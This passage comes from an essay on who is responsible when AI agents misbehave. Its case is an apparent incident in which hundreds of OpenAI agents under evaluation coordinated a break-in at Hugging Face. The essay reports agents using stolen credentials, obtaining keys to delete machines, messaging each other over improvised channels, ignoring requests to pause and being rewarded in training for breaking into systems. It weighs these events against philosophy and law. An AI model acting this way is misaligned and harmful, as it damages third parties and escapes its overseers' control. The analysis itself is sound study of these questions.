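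The agents probably had little incentive to fake their reasoning, since they were trying to fool an automated scorer and did not expect it to read that reasoning. But even sincere reasoning would not show that an agent understood why breaking in was wrong. A small child can say "I'm not allowed to" without understanding what the rule protects. Human writing contains many discussions of hacking and permission, so a model trained on it can produce the right words whether or not anything matters to it.

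### Whether they could have held back

A few agents held back. One concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and declined to join the attack. Another obtained a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either, but kept using stolen credentials.

In a third case, an agent found a way to send email from the outside machine and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked for consent on the message board. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it.

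These cases count against the idea that the agents had to attack. In an influential account, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza treat control as largely a matter of responding to reasons, which means that somebody with control would act differently if given a good enough reason. The agent that dropped the email seems to meet that test, at least for that decision. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours joined the attack, and ethical concerns rarely changed what they did. Models also generate text partly at random, so the agent that declined may have differed from the others only by chance.

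Fischer and Ravizza add that the process behind the action must be the person's own. This makes it harder to blame the agents, because OpenAI explains much of their behaviour by how it trained them. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to change the time on a social media post, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent took over the machine to make the change, and OpenAI's training rewarded that too. Such rewards make a model more likely to do similar things again.

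OpenAI also found that agents had learned to exchange messages through improvised channels, probably because it had trained them to collaborate using an official tool. The main model, trained to be persistent, rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

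Training can explain the agents' behaviour without excusing it, just as a thief who grew up among thieves may still be to blame. But an adult has usually had years to reflect on their upbringing and resist it, whereas the agents had days at most, and nothing they concluded changed their weights. Their developer also chose the rewards, though it did not mean to reward cheating. The more completely training explains the attack, the more reason there is to examine the role of the people who designed that training.

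The agents therefore had something like knowledge, and their control was patchy. That is more than Matthias or Sparrow had reason to expect of a machine, but less than we would require before blaming an adult. The agents are closer to young children, whom we correct and restrain while holding their guardians responsible for supervising them.

### What "the model" is

Anyone who blames the model has to say what they mean by "the model". It could be the weights, a checkpoint (a version of the weights saved at one point in training), a single running copy with its own task and memory, or a group of copies.

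The weights are hard to hold responsible, though they are the obvious candidate because they persist after the attack and shape what every copy does. The agent that declined to join probably ran on the same weights as most of the attackers, so blaming the weights would mean blaming the same thing for both the attack and the refusal.

A running copy is closer to a human suspect, because its transcript records what that copy considered and did. But most of the copies that coordinated the attack had stopped running by early on 12 July, so nobody could have questioned or corrected them after that. Some also lost part of their memory during the attack. When the system reset an agent's container, the agent's memory returned to an earlier state but its messages stayed on the board, so it could find an order there that it had no record of giving.

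Copies can also pass on their work. The agent that started the main message board sent its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent called the first a predecessor and went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. If they were people, we would blame the second for what it did with the notes and the first for what it had started. We can divide the blame this way here only if each copy counts as a separate agent.

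The group has some claim to be a single agent because its members divided up the work and let one another veto plans. But one agent gave the others only about forty seconds to object to a risky proposal, and another complained that agents had ignored its requests to pause. Unlike a company, the group had no rules to establish when a decision was its own, only message board habits that agents often broke.

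### Punishment, recall or containment

OpenAI's response to the attack shows what it treated as the model in practice. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the internal model's family and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped training and running models derived from the main one. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which staff had missed. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model.

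OpenAI's decisions would make little sense as punishment. It shut down relatives of the model without saying that each had taken part, and punishing a relative for another's offence is unjust. GPT-5.6 Sol did take part, yet it remained available to the public. Risk explains both decisions better than guilt does, because related models might behave the same way, while the public version of Sol had safeguards that the test had removed.

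Containment is the best description of what OpenAI did. It kept the weights in restricted storage instead of destroying them, and it set conditions for bringing models back into use. A developer can contain a model without deciding whether the model deserves it, just as a hospital can isolate a patient without blaming them for being infectious. OpenAI's response also resembled a recall, since it removed copies of the weights from the places where researchers had used them, but companies usually recall products from customers, and this model had none.

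### Legal devices that keep humans responsible

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, criminal law treats a person who commits a crime through a blameless intermediary as the perpetrator. If a poisoner tells a nurse that a syringe contains medicine, and the nurse injects the patient, the law treats the poisoner as the killer. The doctrine fits the operator of exploit_agent but not the July attack, because nobody at OpenAI had a criminal purpose like the poisoner's.

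The doctrine also gives prosecutors a reason not to call the model guilty. If the model knew what it was doing, it would no longer be an innocent intermediary, and the operator's lawyer could argue that the operator had only helped it. Courts can convict helpers too, but the argument would complicate a simple case.

Another analogy is the company, which courts hold liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. Courts also sometimes treat a senior officer's intent as the company's own. This works because a company, unlike a model, has money to pay with and managers who can change how it behaves.

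Roman law had a more limited device, the *peculium*, a fund that a master gave a slave to manage. The master was fully liable for deals the slave made on his orders, but liable only up to the fund's value for deals that merely concerned the fund. Governments could require anyone who runs a powerful agent to set money aside for victims, without making the agent a legal person. Capping liability at that amount would be a mistake, because victims would bear any losses above it.

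Mukherjee and Chang propose what they call operational agency. They begin with a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, the user never asked for any copying, and the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool.

They propose that courts continue to treat the AI as property and examine how it operated as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would use the AI's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. A causal diagram would then help the court divide responsibility among those who developed, modified, deployed and used the system.

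For the July attack, the most useful part of the method would be its examination of safety design, because people chose to run the agents with fewer safeguards. Its stand-in for intent is much weaker, because the agents plainly aimed to get into Hugging Face, but this is poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to. A court could reasonably use the method to decide whether a developer had been negligent, but using it to prove a developer's criminal intent would risk convicting people for an aim that only their software had.

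### Should a model be a legal person?

Courts have so far refused to treat AI systems as persons. In 2022, for example, a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU has not created one.

The practical case for giving AI agents legal personhood is that victims would always have somebody to sue. If the law required every agent to hold funds or insurance, a hospital could claim against the agent without first finding out whether the developer, the evaluator or the operator had been careless. This would help most when the operator is untraceable. But operators who hide are the least likely to register or insure an agent, and compulsory insurance for developers and known operators would give victims the same money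 without making agents legal persons.

Legal personhood could also protect the companies it was supposed to restrain. A developer could place its riskiest agents in legal persons with very little money, much as some businesses use shell companies, and leave victims to sue those instead of the developer. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but if the AI were a person, they could try to present it as another party at fault. Courts or legislatures would also have to decide whether 700 copies of a model were one defendant or 700, and whether a retrained model still owed its predecessor's debts.

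Legal personhood for AI could also obscure human responsibility. The history of companies partly supports this concern. Incorporation often makes it harder to establish which managers committed a crime, although it does not protect those who did. Obscuring responsibility would do more harm with AI, because only the people who chose the training, the safeguards and the task can pay compensation or be deterred by punishment.

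Some argue separately that an AI able to suffer would deserve legal protection for its own sake, but this would not settle who should pay for a break-in. Dog owners, for example, still pay when their dogs bite someone, even though animal welfare laws protect dogs from cruelty.
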